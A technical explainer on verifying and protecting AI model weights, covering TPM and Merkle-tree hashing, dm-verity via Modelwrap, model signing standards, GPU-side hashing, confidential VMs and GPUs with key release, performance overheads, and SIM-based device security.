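A TPM can hash data itself, but each command carries only a small piece, commonly 1,024 bytes. In *simTPM* (2019), a study of running a TPM on a SIM card, a laptop's TPM took 21 milliseconds to hash 32 bytes. Suppose that a full 1,024-byte command takes no longer, which is generous to the chip. The rented server's 100 GB of weights would then need

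$$\frac{100 \times 10^9}{1024} \approx 98 \text{ million commands}, \qquad 98 \text{ million} \times 0.021 \text{ s} \approx 24 \text{ days}.$$

This is a rough estimate, and TPMs vary. A Raspberry Pi's TPM took 50 milliseconds in the same study and would need about eight weeks. *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) gives about 9 milliseconds for a PCR extension on a hardware TPM, at which speed the job would still take ten days. Even the camera's 20 MB model would delay every restart by about seven minutes.

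A main processor can hash the weights in minutes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports times of up to 26 seconds for an 8.6 GB model. At that rate, 100 GB would take about five minutes. So the main processor or the GPU hashes the weights, and the isolated element only records, compares or signs the resulting 32-byte hash. The signature is then only as trustworthy as the code that did the hashing, so earlier code has to measure that code before it runs.

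### Hash trees

With a single digest of the whole file, the machine has to read all 100 GB before it can verify any of it. A *Merkle tree* lets the machine check each piece separately. The machine cuts the file into blocks and hashes each one. It then packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until only one hash, the *root*, remains.

With SHA-256 and blocks of 4,096 bytes (4 KB), each block has room for 128 hashes. For the server's weights, the tree looks like this:

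| Level | Number of 4 KB blocks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 24,414,063 | The model |
| Hash level 1 | 190,735 | A hash of every block of weights |
| Hash level 2 | 1,491 | A hash of every level 1 block |
| Hash level 3 | 12 | A hash of every level 2 block |
| Hash level 4 | 1 | A hash of every level 3 block |
| Root | (32 bytes) | A hash of the level 4 block |

The hash blocks add up to 787 MB, or about 0.8% extra storage.

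To check one block of weights $d$, the machine fetches the four hash blocks above it, $B_1$ to $B_4$, and confirms that

$$H(d) \in B_1, \quad H(B_1) \in B_2, \quad H(B_2) \in B_3, \quad H(B_3) \in B_4, \quad H(B_4) = R,$$

where $R$ is the root and each hash must appear at the exact position reserved for it. Without the rule about positions, an attacker could shuffle genuine blocks. The whole check takes five hashes. After the first read, the machine can keep the verified hash blocks in memory, so the next block of weights usually takes one hash. Reading the entire file in order takes about 24.6 million hashes, less than 1% more than hashing the blocks alone.

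The tree can sit on a disk that the attacker controls. If they alter a block of weights, they also have to alter its hash in level 1, which changes the hash of that level 1 block, and so on up to the root. Only the 32-byte root needs protection.

### Checking every read

The Linux component dm-verity performs this check whenever a program reads from a protected disk. The program needs no changes. It receives the data if the block passes and a read error if it doesn't. According to Tinfoil (2026), Android phones have checked their system partition this way since 2013.

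Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models inside trusted execution environments, uses dm-verity for weights through an open-source tool, Modelwrap. An ordinary attestation report would miss them, because the hardware measures a virtual machine at launch and the inference server reads the weights from disk afterwards. Modelwrap therefore fixes the permitted weights in advance:

1. It downloads an exact version of a model from Hugging Face, the main public model repository, and packs the files into a read-only disk image.
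2. It builds the tree over that image and outputs the root.
3. The operator puts the root into the kernel's command line, which the hardware measures at launch along with the kernel.
4. When the inference server loads the model, dm-verity checks each block against the root.

Tinfoil's *attestation architecture* adds a link to this chain by putting the hash of a configuration file on the command line. The startup code checks the file against that hash before it mounts the weights. With either design, a client who accepts the launch measurement accepts one particular set of weights and a kernel that won't read any other.

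Modelwrap prevents a server from loading the wrong weights. This is stricter than *Attestable Audit*, where a server with the wrong weights still runs and the evidence reveals the mismatch. The host can still corrupt the disk on purpose, but this only causes an outage.

Tinfoil benchmarked three models from 549 MB to 554 GB and found a 0.8% storage overhead for each. Packing the largest, Kimi K2, was a one-time step that took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Verification made loading from a fast drive take about 80% longer when none of the data was already in memory. According to Tinfoil, Linux 6.19 has since made such reads about 35% faster. Once the weights are on the GPU, dm-verity adds no overhead. The loading delay hardly matters for a server that restarts once a month, but it would matter for a service that starts new copies whenever traffic rises.

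The root depends on every byte of the disk image, including how the filesystem arranges the files, so packing identical weights with different versions of the packing software can produce different roots. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) packs inside a fixed software image so that anyone can repeat the process and compare roots. It also derives the hash tree's settings from values in the attested configuration, because the host could tamper with settings stored on the disk.

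A customer using a public model can download the same version, run Modelwrap and check that the root matches the attested one. If the model is private, the customer can only check that the root is the same as before, and has to take the developer's word for which model it belongs to.

None of this requires a TEE. The camera's 20 MB model needs only 40 hash blocks and three hashes per uncached read. If the camera boots with GRUB, a root hash on the kernel command line is measured into PCR 8, which the TPM's quote can cover.

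### Signing a model

A customer with a root or a digest still needs to know whose model it belongs to. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for this. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a *manifest* and signs it. The software stores the result in a separate file, so the model's files don't change. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the layers of that file: the manifest, an envelope that adds the signature, and an outer bundle in the format of Sigstore, an open-source signing system.

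Publishers can sign model weights with a company certificate, a self-signed certificate or a bare key. They can also use Sigstore to tie the signature to an online identity, so they don't have to guard a long-lived key.

Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) argues that one signed manifest should cover a model's weights, configuration files and tokenizer. If each were signed separately, an attacker could combine files from different versions, such as the current weights and last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. With a single manifest, users can still check only the files they need, and for extremely large files the manifest can list hashes of portions.

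NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog this way since March 2025. Its worked example is DashCamNet, a vision model similar to the one in the city's camera. The user downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs a free tool that compares them.

NVIDIA's signing process has two weaknesses. In its instructions, the certificate comes from the same catalogue service as the model, so an attacker who took over that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change. NVIDIA also signs just before publication, so the signature can't reveal tampering between training and signing. Gan and Ghodsi cite a case of insider tampering in which an intern sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. The Coalition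 for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, and again at publication.

A signature identifies who published a file, and a measurement identifies which file a machine loaded. A customer needs both, because a rented server could store a signed model and run a different one, and an attested digest doesn't help a customer who can't connect it to a publisher. The publisher's signed manifest can supply the reference values that a verifier needs to check the measurement.

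The signed manifest can't yet be compared directly with Modelwrap's root, because the manifest lists hashes of files and the root covers a disk image. Someone has to check the signed files and then rebuild the image from them to get the matching root. An old model with known problems still passes a signature check, just as an old kernel does.

### Between the check and the use

A signature check can detect changes made to a file between signing and checking, but not later ones. The Coalition for Secure AI advises users to verify right after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory. OpenSSF likewise recommends a check each time someone uses the model. How much opportunity remains to change the file undetected depends on where the check happens.

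| Where the check happens | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|
| After download | The files in storage |
| Just before loading | The files, in the moments between the check and the read |
| On every disk read | Data on its way to the GPU, or in GPU memory |
| In GPU memory, once | The weights in GPU memory, after the check |

On a rented server, the provider's hypervisor can defeat a check made just before loading, because it supplies the virtual disk and can give the checking program and the inference server different files. Tinfoil gives this as its reason for not relying on signatures alone. dm-verity prevents this substitution because the inference server receives the same data that passed the check.

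The weights then move to the GPU. An attacker who can reach the connection or the GPU's memory can alter them there, and a check on the main processor won't detect the change.

### Hashing on the GPU

Hashing the weights after they arrive in GPU memory would close that part of the gap. It also suits hardware that loads weights from storage into the GPU without going through the main processor.

Gan and Ghodsi built such a system, Sentry, for NVIDIA GPUs. Thousands of GPU threads each hash one 8 KB block of the model, then combine the results in a Merkle tree. The main obstacle is that PyTorch, the most common framework for running models, scatters a model's layers across GPU memory. Copying them into one continuous stretch would take as much extra memory as the model itself. Sentry instead gives the threads a lookup table of where each layer starts, which took 54 MB of extra memory for an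 8.6 GB model.

With this method, Sentry hashed models between 11 and 269 times faster than ordinary signing software on a 64-core machine. The speedup depended partly on the hash function, and the 269-fold figure is for SHA-3. Modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256, and for that function the speedup was at most 30 times on the workstation GPU and 52 times on an A100 data-centre GPU. Some of the speedup probably comes from the Merkle tree rather than the GPU, because the baseline hashed the file as one sequential stream, and a 64-core processor could also compute a tree in parallel.

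The signing step added 9 milliseconds. For this step, Sentry copies the private signing key into GPU memory, where it lacks the protection of an isolated element. Its threat model also assumes that the machine running the check is honest and that tampering happens only before the weights reach the GPU. Those assumptions may be acceptable to a company running Sentry on its own hardware, but they would not be to a customer renting the server.

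*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, an October 2025 paper by Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs, describes a design that builds a Merkle tree on the GPU. The hashing and the model sit inside one hardware-protected boundary, with the hypervisor, storage and connections outside it. Several GPUs can each hash their own part of a model and combine the results into one root.

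Most of the protection is still only planned. The paper's table of capabilities lists GPU hashing, faster verification and PyTorch integration as available, but lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification only for a future with Intel TDX Connect, an extension that brings GPUs inside the boundary of Intel's confidential VMs. Without it, the host, which the design treats as an adversary, could interfere with the hashing itself.

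The speed claims also need caution. Spoczynski and Melara write that the time to verify a 100 GB model drops from minutes to seconds, and elsewhere mention less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but they report no measurements for either. At the 32 GB per second they give for the link to the GPU, copying 100 GB takes about three seconds, and hashing cannot finish before the copy does. A total of seconds is therefore plausible, but the tenth of a second implied by a millisecond per gigabyte is not.

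Some of the published code also leaves a gap between checking the weights and loading them for use, which the design is supposed to prevent. The sample PyTorch loader reads the model file, hashes that copy on the GPU, and then reads the file from disk again to load the model. An attacker could swap the file between the two reads. The method for models too big for one GPU's memory has a similar problem. It loads, hashes and frees each chunk in turn, so the weights must be loaded again before use. A 100 GB model would exceed the 48 to 80 GB of memory on the high-end GPUs that the paper mentions, so it would have to be split across several GPUs to avoid this.

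Even a perfect check of the weights in GPU memory only shows that they were correct when the check ran. The paper includes a command that re-verifies a running model every 30 seconds, but the weights can still change between checks. Preventing this requires memory that outsiders cannot write to, and therefore a TEE on the accelerator.

### Quantised, fine-tuned and adapted models

Operators rarely run a model exactly as its developer released it. *Quantisation* stores each weight in fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the server's weights from 100 GB to about 25 GB. The digest changes completely, so it can't show whether the new file is a faithful conversion. If the conversion software always gives the same output, a customer with the original weights can repeat the conversion and compare the results. Otherwise they have to trust whoever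 did it, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI wants a new signature for every quantised, fine-tuned or distilled version. The same issue would arise if the city converted a signed vision model into the format of its camera's neural processor.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record that links the original model to its quantised version. The record would contain the hashes of both files, the conversion tool, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Verifiers would reject a model with unusually large errors. The proposal, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, expired in October 2026. The error limits would catch crude tampering, but probably not the attack that the draft cites, in which a model looks harmless at full precision and misbehaves once quantised. An attacker could prepare the original weights so that normal rounding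 produces the bad behaviour, and the errors would then look normal.

*Fine-tuning* (further training on new data) takes less work to re-hash if it changes only part of the model. If it rewrites 2 GB of the 100 GB, the machine can re-hash those blocks and the hash blocks above them, about 2% of the work, and keep the rest of the tree. Sentry can also record a digest for each layer, which lets an auditor confirm that the layers meant to stay frozen are identical to the original's. Neither method saves work when the training changes every layer.

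Spoczynski and Melara estimate that hashing 10,000 model variants of 50 GB each, one after another on a processor, would take 50 to 100 hours. They propose verifying shared parts only once and reusing the result. But if an attacker changes the weights after that check, the change will go undetected each time the saved result is reused.

An adapter, such as one made with the popular LoRA method, is a small file of extra weights that the server combines with the base model. It changes the model's behavior but not the base model's files, so their digest still matches the reference value. A verifier who checks only the 100 GB of base weights would miss the adapter.

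The evidence therefore has to cover both the adapter and which base model it goes with. This is simple when the server loads one adapter at startup, because the operator can give it its own dm-verity root in the measured configuration. Many servers instead load adapters on request, long after launch. The measured configuration could then name the permitted adapters or the keys allowed to sign them, and the measured inference software could refuse anything else. Spoczynski and Melara write that current attestation systems cannot cover a changing combination of models, adapters and prompt templates while letting a verifier check each part efficiently.

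## Running the check and the model inside a trusted execution environment

A customer can use a TPM's quote to check which software a rented server started, but the provider can still interfere with that software afterwards. A TEE isolates the checking code, the inference software and the model from the provider, so its signed report also shows that the provider's own software can't access them.

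A processor needs the weights and the prompt in readable form to run a model, because techniques for computing on encrypted data are still too immature for AI inference. A trusted execution environment (TEE) limits where those readable copies exist. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, notes that breakpoints and other debugging tools do not work on a TEE.

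### Split worlds, enclaves and whole virtual machines

Arm's TrustZone, found in most phone-class processors, divides a device into a normal world and a secure world. Android or Linux runs in the normal world, and a small second operating system runs in the secure world with a few trusted programs. The hardware stops the normal world from reading the secure world's memory. If the city's camera has such a processor, a secure-world program could hash the vision model before each start, or even run the model. Running the model there may be impractical, because device makers tend to reserve little memory for the secure world, and a 20 MB model needs working memory beyond its own size. TrustZone also doesn't define a signed report, so the device's maker has to supply the signing key and the code that uses it.

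Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect an *enclave*, a region inside an ordinary application. Developers have to split their program into a protected and an unprotected part, which is a lot of work for something as large as an inference server. Confidential VMs, built on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine and can run existing software almost unchanged. Fuhry (2024), in *Intel TDX Deep Dive*, compares the two Intel designs by listing who can still reach the confidential data, and the same question separates all three types:

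| Design | What the hardware isolates | Who can still reach the data |
|---|---|---|
| TrustZone | One secure world per device | The secure world's operating system and, depending on its design, other programs there |
| SGX enclave | Part of one application | The code inside the enclave |
| Confidential VM | A whole virtual machine | The VM's operating system, its administrators and its applications |

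In October 2026 Intel announced that its Diamond Rapids Xeon server processors will be the last to support SGX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, existing platforms will get security updates into the early 2030s. Intel says customers prefer to isolate whole virtual machines, which are easier to deploy. Researchers have found many vulnerabilities in SGX and TDX, but Intel did not cite security as a reason. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission, after nine years, that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies.

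TDX still depends on SGX, because the program that signs TDX reports is an SGX enclave. Processors after Diamond Rapids will need a different signer. Intel plans to improve TDX attestation but has given no dates.

### From launch to signed report

Suppose the rented server has an Intel processor, and the company runs its inference software in a TDX confidential VM. A customer who wants to send it medical records checks it as follows:

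1. The provider's hypervisor loads the VM's initial contents, mainly its firmware, into protected memory. The TDX module, Intel-signed code that runs in a protected processor mode, hashes those contents as they arrive. This *launch measurement* is final once the VM starts.
2. A measured boot follows inside the VM. The digests go into four *runtime measurement registers*, which work like a TPM's PCRs. By convention the third register covers the kernel's command line, so a root hash for the 100 GB of weights would go there. The fourth is free for later events, such as loading an adapter.
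3. The customer sends a nonce $n$. Software in the VM creates a key pair and puts $H(n \,\|\, pk)$, a hash of the nonce and the new public key, into a field that the TDX module copies into its report along with the measurements.
4. Only software on the same machine can check that report. The VM therefore sends it to the *quoting enclave*, which runs on the host outside the VM. The enclave checks the report and signs it, which turns it into a quote.
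5. The customer checks the signature. A key belonging to that particular processor certifies the quoting enclave's signing key, and Intel certifies the processor's key.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the signing steps in more detail. The host passes along the report and the quote but cannot change either without causing a check to fail. The customer then encrypts the medical records to the public key $pk$. The matching private key exists only inside the VM, so the host can't read the records or redirect them to another machine.

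The TDX measurements don't include the provider's firmware, operating system or hypervisor. These are outside the VM's protected memory, so the customer doesn't need to know which versions the provider runs. With a TPM, the chain of measurements starts with them, and a flaw in any of them undermines everything measured later.

On AMD's SEV-SNP, a security processor inside the chip hashes the launch contents and signs the attestation report with a key that AMD certifies. SEV-SNP has no counterpart to Intel TDX's four runtime registers, so an operator has to either fix everything important in the launch image, for example by including the root hash of the model's weights, or record later events in a virtual TPM that runs inside the confidential VM.

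On both kinds of processor, the attestation report, like a TPM's quote, doesn't show whether an attacker has taken over the inference server after it loaded. But the attacker has to get in through the VM's own interfaces, because controlling the host isn't enough.

### Adding the GPU

A small model may not need a GPU. Intel's *Confidential Computing* recommends running small models on the processor alone, inside TDX or SGX, using its built-in matrix instructions. The server's 50-billion-weight model is too big for that to be practical. It would fit in a single NVIDIA H200, which has 141 GB of memory, but the confidential VM protects only the main processor's memory.

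Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to include an accelerator. In the strictest, only the accelerator can get the decryption key, and the main processor passes along data it can't read. In a more common design with two TEEs, the VM decrypts the data, re-encrypts it for the accelerator, and sends it across. If the accelerator has no TEE, the system can give the VM exclusive use of it, but they warn that this doesn't fully protect the data, which crosses the connection unencrypted.

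Confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 and H200 uses two TEEs, a protected VM on the CPU and the GPU itself. Each GPU has an identity key built into the hardware. At startup, the GPU creates an attestation key and certifies it with the identity key. When software in the VM sends a nonce, the GPU signs a report that contains the nonce and measurements of its firmware and configuration. The VM follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, checks that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values.

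The VM and the GPU also agree on a shared key, using a standard protocol called SPDM. The GPU can't read the VM's protected memory, so the VM encrypts data and places it in a *bounce buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it. Results return the same way, and the host can read only encrypted data.

The VM's quote and the GPU's report have to be linked. If a customer requested them separately, a dishonest provider could connect the VM to an unprotected GPU and get the report from a different, genuine one. Using the same nonce for both requests doesn't prevent this, because the provider can forward the nonce to the other GPU.

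The solution is to have the measured software in the VM check the GPU. Its driver sets up the encrypted session with the GPU that signed the report, and its startup code does not load the model if the GPU fails the check. The VM's quote covers the driver and the startup code, so a customer who has approved both can rely on the check. The VM can also put a hash of the GPU's report in the data field of its own quote, which shows a remote verifier which GPU evidence the VM accepted.

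Intel has developed an extension, TDX Connect, that would let a GPU exchange data with a confidential VM without bounce buffers. Intel expected the necessary software to be ready in late 2025 at the earliest and said that NVIDIA planned to support TDX Connect on its Blackwell GPUs. Schambach and colleagues wrote in 2026 that NVIDIA had not yet done so.

When a model is too big for one GPU, data also travels between GPUs, over links that Pattern Labs and Anthropic left out of their analysis. In November 2026 Microsoft announced a preview that covers these links. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* describes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors with encrypted links. Microsoft designed its demonstration for a single node with four GPUs and a model with 397 billion parameters. Before the model loads, a verifier checks all the signatures, confirms that the evidence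 about the platform's firmware and the evidence about the customer's kernel belong together, and compares each GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's values.

The demonstration runs its verifier locally, so it does not show that a remote customer could check the machine. The preview also has no hypervisor separating the customer's software from the hardware, so the customer's operating system runs directly on the machine, and the customer has to trust and secure all of it.

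### Releasing the key

So far a bad report only warns whoever reads it. *Key release* turns the check into enforcement, because a machine that fails never gets readable weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design, which would work like this on the rented server:

1. The model's developer encrypts the 100 GB of weights and uploads them to the provider's storage. The decryption key stays in a key service.
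2. The VM starts, opens a secure connection to the key service and sends its quote, which includes a public key that the VM has just created.
3. The service checks the quote. If it matches the developer's policy, the service encrypts the decryption key to the VM's public key and sends it back.
4. The VM recovers the key, decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU through the encrypted session.

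If the provider has altered the VM's kernel, the second runtime register has a different value, so the key service refuses to release the key and the provider cannot decrypt the 100 GB of ciphertext. Sealing a key to a TPM has a similar effect and doesn't require a network. But the rule for releasing a sealed key is stored on the machine in advance, whereas the owner of a key service can approve a patched kernel or reject a flawed one for every server at once. The service can also log each request.

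Much depends on who controls the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service, in the developer's account | Some already support TEE attestation | The provider, or someone who takes over the developer's administrator account, can edit the policy and decrypt the weights |
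| A machine the developer owns | The provider can't edit the policy | The developer has to secure the connection, protect the keys and write correct attestation checks |
| Inside the TEE, next to the inference service | The key never leaves protected memory | It is difficult to build, partly because some VM-based TEEs have no lasting storage |

The cloud service is the most convenient, but it is a poor choice for a developer who uses a TEE because they don't trust the provider. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, RAND's recommendations effectively require keeping the key inside the TEE.

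The policy also has to drop old versions with known flaws, as a signed sealing policy does. If it still accepts an inference server with a security hole, an attacker can start that version on genuine hardware, receive the key after an accurate report, and use the hole to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Accepting a TEE in debug mode is just as dangerous, because anyone who controls the host can then read the TEE's memory. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

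### Designs for containers and customers' own hardware

Cloud operators usually manage AI servers with Kubernetes, software that starts and moves groups of containers called pods. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which each pod gets its own small confidential VM. Program images stay encrypted until they arrive in the VM's protected memory. An agent in the VM contacts an outside key broker, which releases the model's key after checking the evidence. NVIDIA says the design does not cover bugs in the application, traffic between applications, or a provider that turns the machine off.

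Another gap is that Kubernetes administrators can normally run `kubectl exec`, which opens a session inside a running container. Schambach and colleagues point out that this gives them root access inside a confidential VM. They can then look for the decrypted weights, and a report that covers only the VM's startup would not reveal this.

EnclaveX gives the keys to the application rather than to the whole VM. A key service that runs in its own TEE first checks the VM and the GPU, then gives a signing key to a module in the VM's kernel. The module hashes the running AI application and signs the result, and the key service sends the decryption key only if the hash matches the user's policy. The kernel also will not copy out the application's memory.

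This protection seems weaker than an SGX enclave's. In the tests, EnclaveX's software ran in a mode that relies on the VM's memory encryption and adds none of its own. Only the kernel then prevents an administrator in the VM from reading the application's memory, so a kernel bug could expose the weights. Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads* describes a different remedy, which the company is still developing. A policy inside each pod's VM will specify which management commands the VM accepts, which could block the session before it opens.

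Some developers have to give their models to customers who insist on running them on their own hardware, where the customers could steal the weights. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this situation. The model's developer signs a set of conditions, and a key broker sends each machine a single-use challenge. The machine's processor and, where required, its GPU must return evidence that combines the challenge with a measurement of the running software and a key for receiving the secret. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a business that keeps its records and its AI agent in-house while the model's provider allows only an approved program to use the weights.

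OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. The tests available to anyone who downloads the standard are much weaker. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the test suite also use synthetic certificates and skip the GPU's signatures entirely. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works, but a developer still has to test the actual machines.

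Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends checking, before releasing a key, that the machine is in an approved state and that the model and other files come from a trusted source. Both checks are needed because an approved machine can load a poisoned model and a compromised machine can run a genuine one. Microsoft also treats each release as a lease that expires unless the machine keeps supplying fresh evidence that it is in the approved state.

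The key service can refuse to renew a lease, but it can't delete a key or weights that are already in the machine's memory. The approved, measured software has to delete them when the lease runs out. Microsoft says sites without a network connection must check evidence locally, and should postpone risky operations if the hardware can't provide acceptable evidence.

### What it costs in speed

Recent measurements of the cost disagree widely:

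| Source | Hardware | Workload | Reported cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 with Intel TDX | Llama 3.1 8B, 128 tokens in and 128 out, batches of 1 to 64 | 35.0–62.8% in throughput and 35.2–73.9% in the time between tokens |
| Same | Same | Same model, one request at a time, 32 to 1,024 tokens in | 11.2–38.3% in the time to the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 GPUs with Intel TDX | Language model inference | About 1–3% in throughput when well configured, 30–40% with standard software |

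Schambach and colleagues measured the largest slowdowns with small batches and short prompts. Their percentages for throughput and for the time between tokens are most consistent if the throughput figure means how much more the ordinary machine produced than confidential mode did. On that reading, confidential mode lost about 26 to 39% of the ordinary machine's output, still a large loss.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on one machine with confidential mode on and off. They attribute the slowdown to a fixed delay on each operation that involves the main processor and to the encryption of traffic between GPUs. Computation on the GPU itself is no slower.

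Batch size matters because the overhead per step is fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that confidential mode adds 2 milliseconds to each step. If the GPU needs 4 milliseconds for a step, the step takes 50% longer. If a large batch keeps the GPU busy for 100 milliseconds, the step takes only 2% longer.

Poor configuration may explain part of the gap between the two papers, but they used different GPUs and software, so it's hard to say how much. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and their 1–3% is probably best read as what a well-tuned system can reach. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a clear delay for users and a stable loss of throughput with two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. It advises operators to measure their own model at full load instead of assuming a single overhead figure.

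Attestation is quick. Checking the VM and the GPU took 1.16 seconds on average in the EnclaveX tests, and checking the application added about 0.015 seconds. The verifier ran on the same machine, so these times exclude network delays. The test machine was a pre-production model whose signatures Intel's verification software could not check, so Schambach and colleagues skipped that step. They also skipped some of the GPU's measurements. Even if attestation took several times longer, the delay would hardly matter for a server that loads 100 GB of weights and then runs for weeks.

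### The trusted computing base compared with a TPM's

A TEE removes the provider's software from the trusted computing base but adds complicated hardware and a second manufacturer. For the rented server, the difference looks like this:

| Component | Ordinary server with a TPM | Confidential VM with a confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's firmware, operating system and hypervisor | Trusted | Not trusted, though they can stop the VM |
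| Main processor | Trusted to run code correctly | Also trusted to isolate and encrypt the VM's memory |
| Signer of the report | The TPM | The quoting enclave on Intel, the security processor on AMD |
| GPU and its firmware | Trusted, usually without evidence | Trusted, with a signed report |
| Operating system, drivers and inference software that run the model | Trusted | Trusted |

The last row covers a lot of software. A confidential VM that serves a language model usually contains a full Linux kernel, GPU drivers and a big inference program, and an exploitable bug in any of them can expose the weights. Microsoft plans to let customers on AMD processors put their most sensitive code into a smaller confidential VM, which their main VM starts but cannot read. That would suit a key broker or a program that signs transactions. It would do less for the inference server, which needs the drivers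 and the weights in the same place.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the model's developer builds the VM's software, the provider and the customer can't tell whether the developer added code that leaks prompts, and if the provider builds it, the developer can't tell whether the provider added code that leaks the weights. Publishing the source code isn't enough, because the finished program may not match it. Their main remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published source and get exactly the same file. The customer can then check that the measurement in the quote corresponds to code that people have read.

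A TEE also gives limited protection against people with physical access, such as the provider's staff. Intel (2025) treats attacks that place a device on the memory connection as out of scope for its confidential computing technology.

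## Using a SIM or another secure element in a device

The roadside camera needs a SIM to send its vehicle counts over the mobile network. If that SIM could also do some of a TPM's work, the city would not have to buy another chip, and the keys would be stored in hardware designed with theft in mind.

### Inside a SIM

A SIM is a smart card. *SIMURAI* (Lisowski, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a complete small computer with its own processor, memory, file system and operating system. The chips in such cards often have only tens of kilobytes of working memory and hundreds of kilobytes of permanent storage (Welte, 2025, *Security Issues regarding GSMA eSIMs / eUICCs + Javacard*).

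The SIM's main secret is a key that the mobile operator also holds. When the camera joins the network, the operator sends a random number, the SIM uses the key to compute an answer, and the operator checks it. The key never leaves the card. Operators can also install small programs, called applets, on the SIM. These are usually written for Java Card, a cut-down version of Java for smart cards.

An eSIM does the same job on a chip soldered into the device. The subscription is downloaded as a *profile*, which contains the operator's keys, files and applets. One chip can hold profiles from several operators.

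Programs on the camera reach the SIM through the modem, the part that handles the mobile connection. Each command has a four-byte header, which includes a code for the operation, and usually at most 255 bytes of data. The SIM replies with up to 256 bytes and a two-byte status code. The SIM can't start an exchange, but it can use a special status code to signal that it has a command waiting. The modem then fetches the command and carries it out, for example by sending a text message or reporting the device's location.

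These short commands make a SIM even slower than a TPM at hashing a model. A prototype SIM took 72 milliseconds to hash 32 bytes. If a full 255-byte command took no longer, hashing the camera's 20 MB model would take about 78,000 commands and an hour and a half. So the main processor has to do the hashing, as with a TPM.

### Protecting the camera's connection with IoT SAFE

*IoT SAFE* (2021), a white paper from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, describes an applet that protects a device's connection to a server. The connection uses TLS, the protocol that secures websites, but here both the device and the server have to prove their identities. According to GSMA, most providers of connected devices keep their credentials in ordinary flash memory, where an intruder can copy them.

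With IoT SAFE, the camera would connect to the traffic control centre like this:

1. The camera's TLS software contacts the control centre's server and passes the secret parts of the handshake to the SIM.
2. The server sends its certificate, which the SIM checks against the credentials it already stores.
3. The SIM signs a digest of the exchange with its private key. The server checks the signature against the camera's certificate.
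4. The SIM works out the session keys, which last for this one connection. The camera's main processor uses them to encrypt the counts.

A simpler version of the applet, for weaker devices, replaces the certificates with a secret that the SIM and the server share. The card's manufacturer can install the applet before the SIM ships, or the operator can include it in an eSIM profile.

A successful handshake proves that a particular SIM took part, but not what software the camera is running. If someone replaces the camera's operating system with one that generates false vehicle counts, the new system sends the SIM the same commands as the original, the SIM signs, and the control centre receives the false counts over a properly authenticated connection. A thief could also put the SIM in a laptop and send counts from there.

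IoT SAFE stops an intruder from copying the camera's long-term key, so someone who breaks in over the network can misuse the key only while they have access to the camera. GSMA adds that the SIM could encrypt the data if the device sends only a few bytes a day. This might work for traffic counts, but the camera's software would still supply the numbers.

The white paper also proposes storing certificates that describe the approved software on the SIM, so that the device starts only if its software matches. A protected part of the processor, such as TrustZone, has to control both the startup and the link to the SIM. This is secure boot with the reference data stored on the SIM. The camera's own boot code makes the comparison, and the control centre gets no signed measurements.

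### Putting a TPM on a SIM

To report on the camera's software, a SIM would have to record measurements as well as hold keys. Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel built such a SIM for *simTPM*, using a programmable smart card and an Android development board. Phones usually run their TPM as a program inside a TEE, which starts late in the boot process, so the TPM cannot record the earliest stages. This kind of TPM also mainly serves the phone's manufacturer. A SIM can be ready as soon as the phone has power, and owners can move it to a new phone along with the keys that unlock their data.

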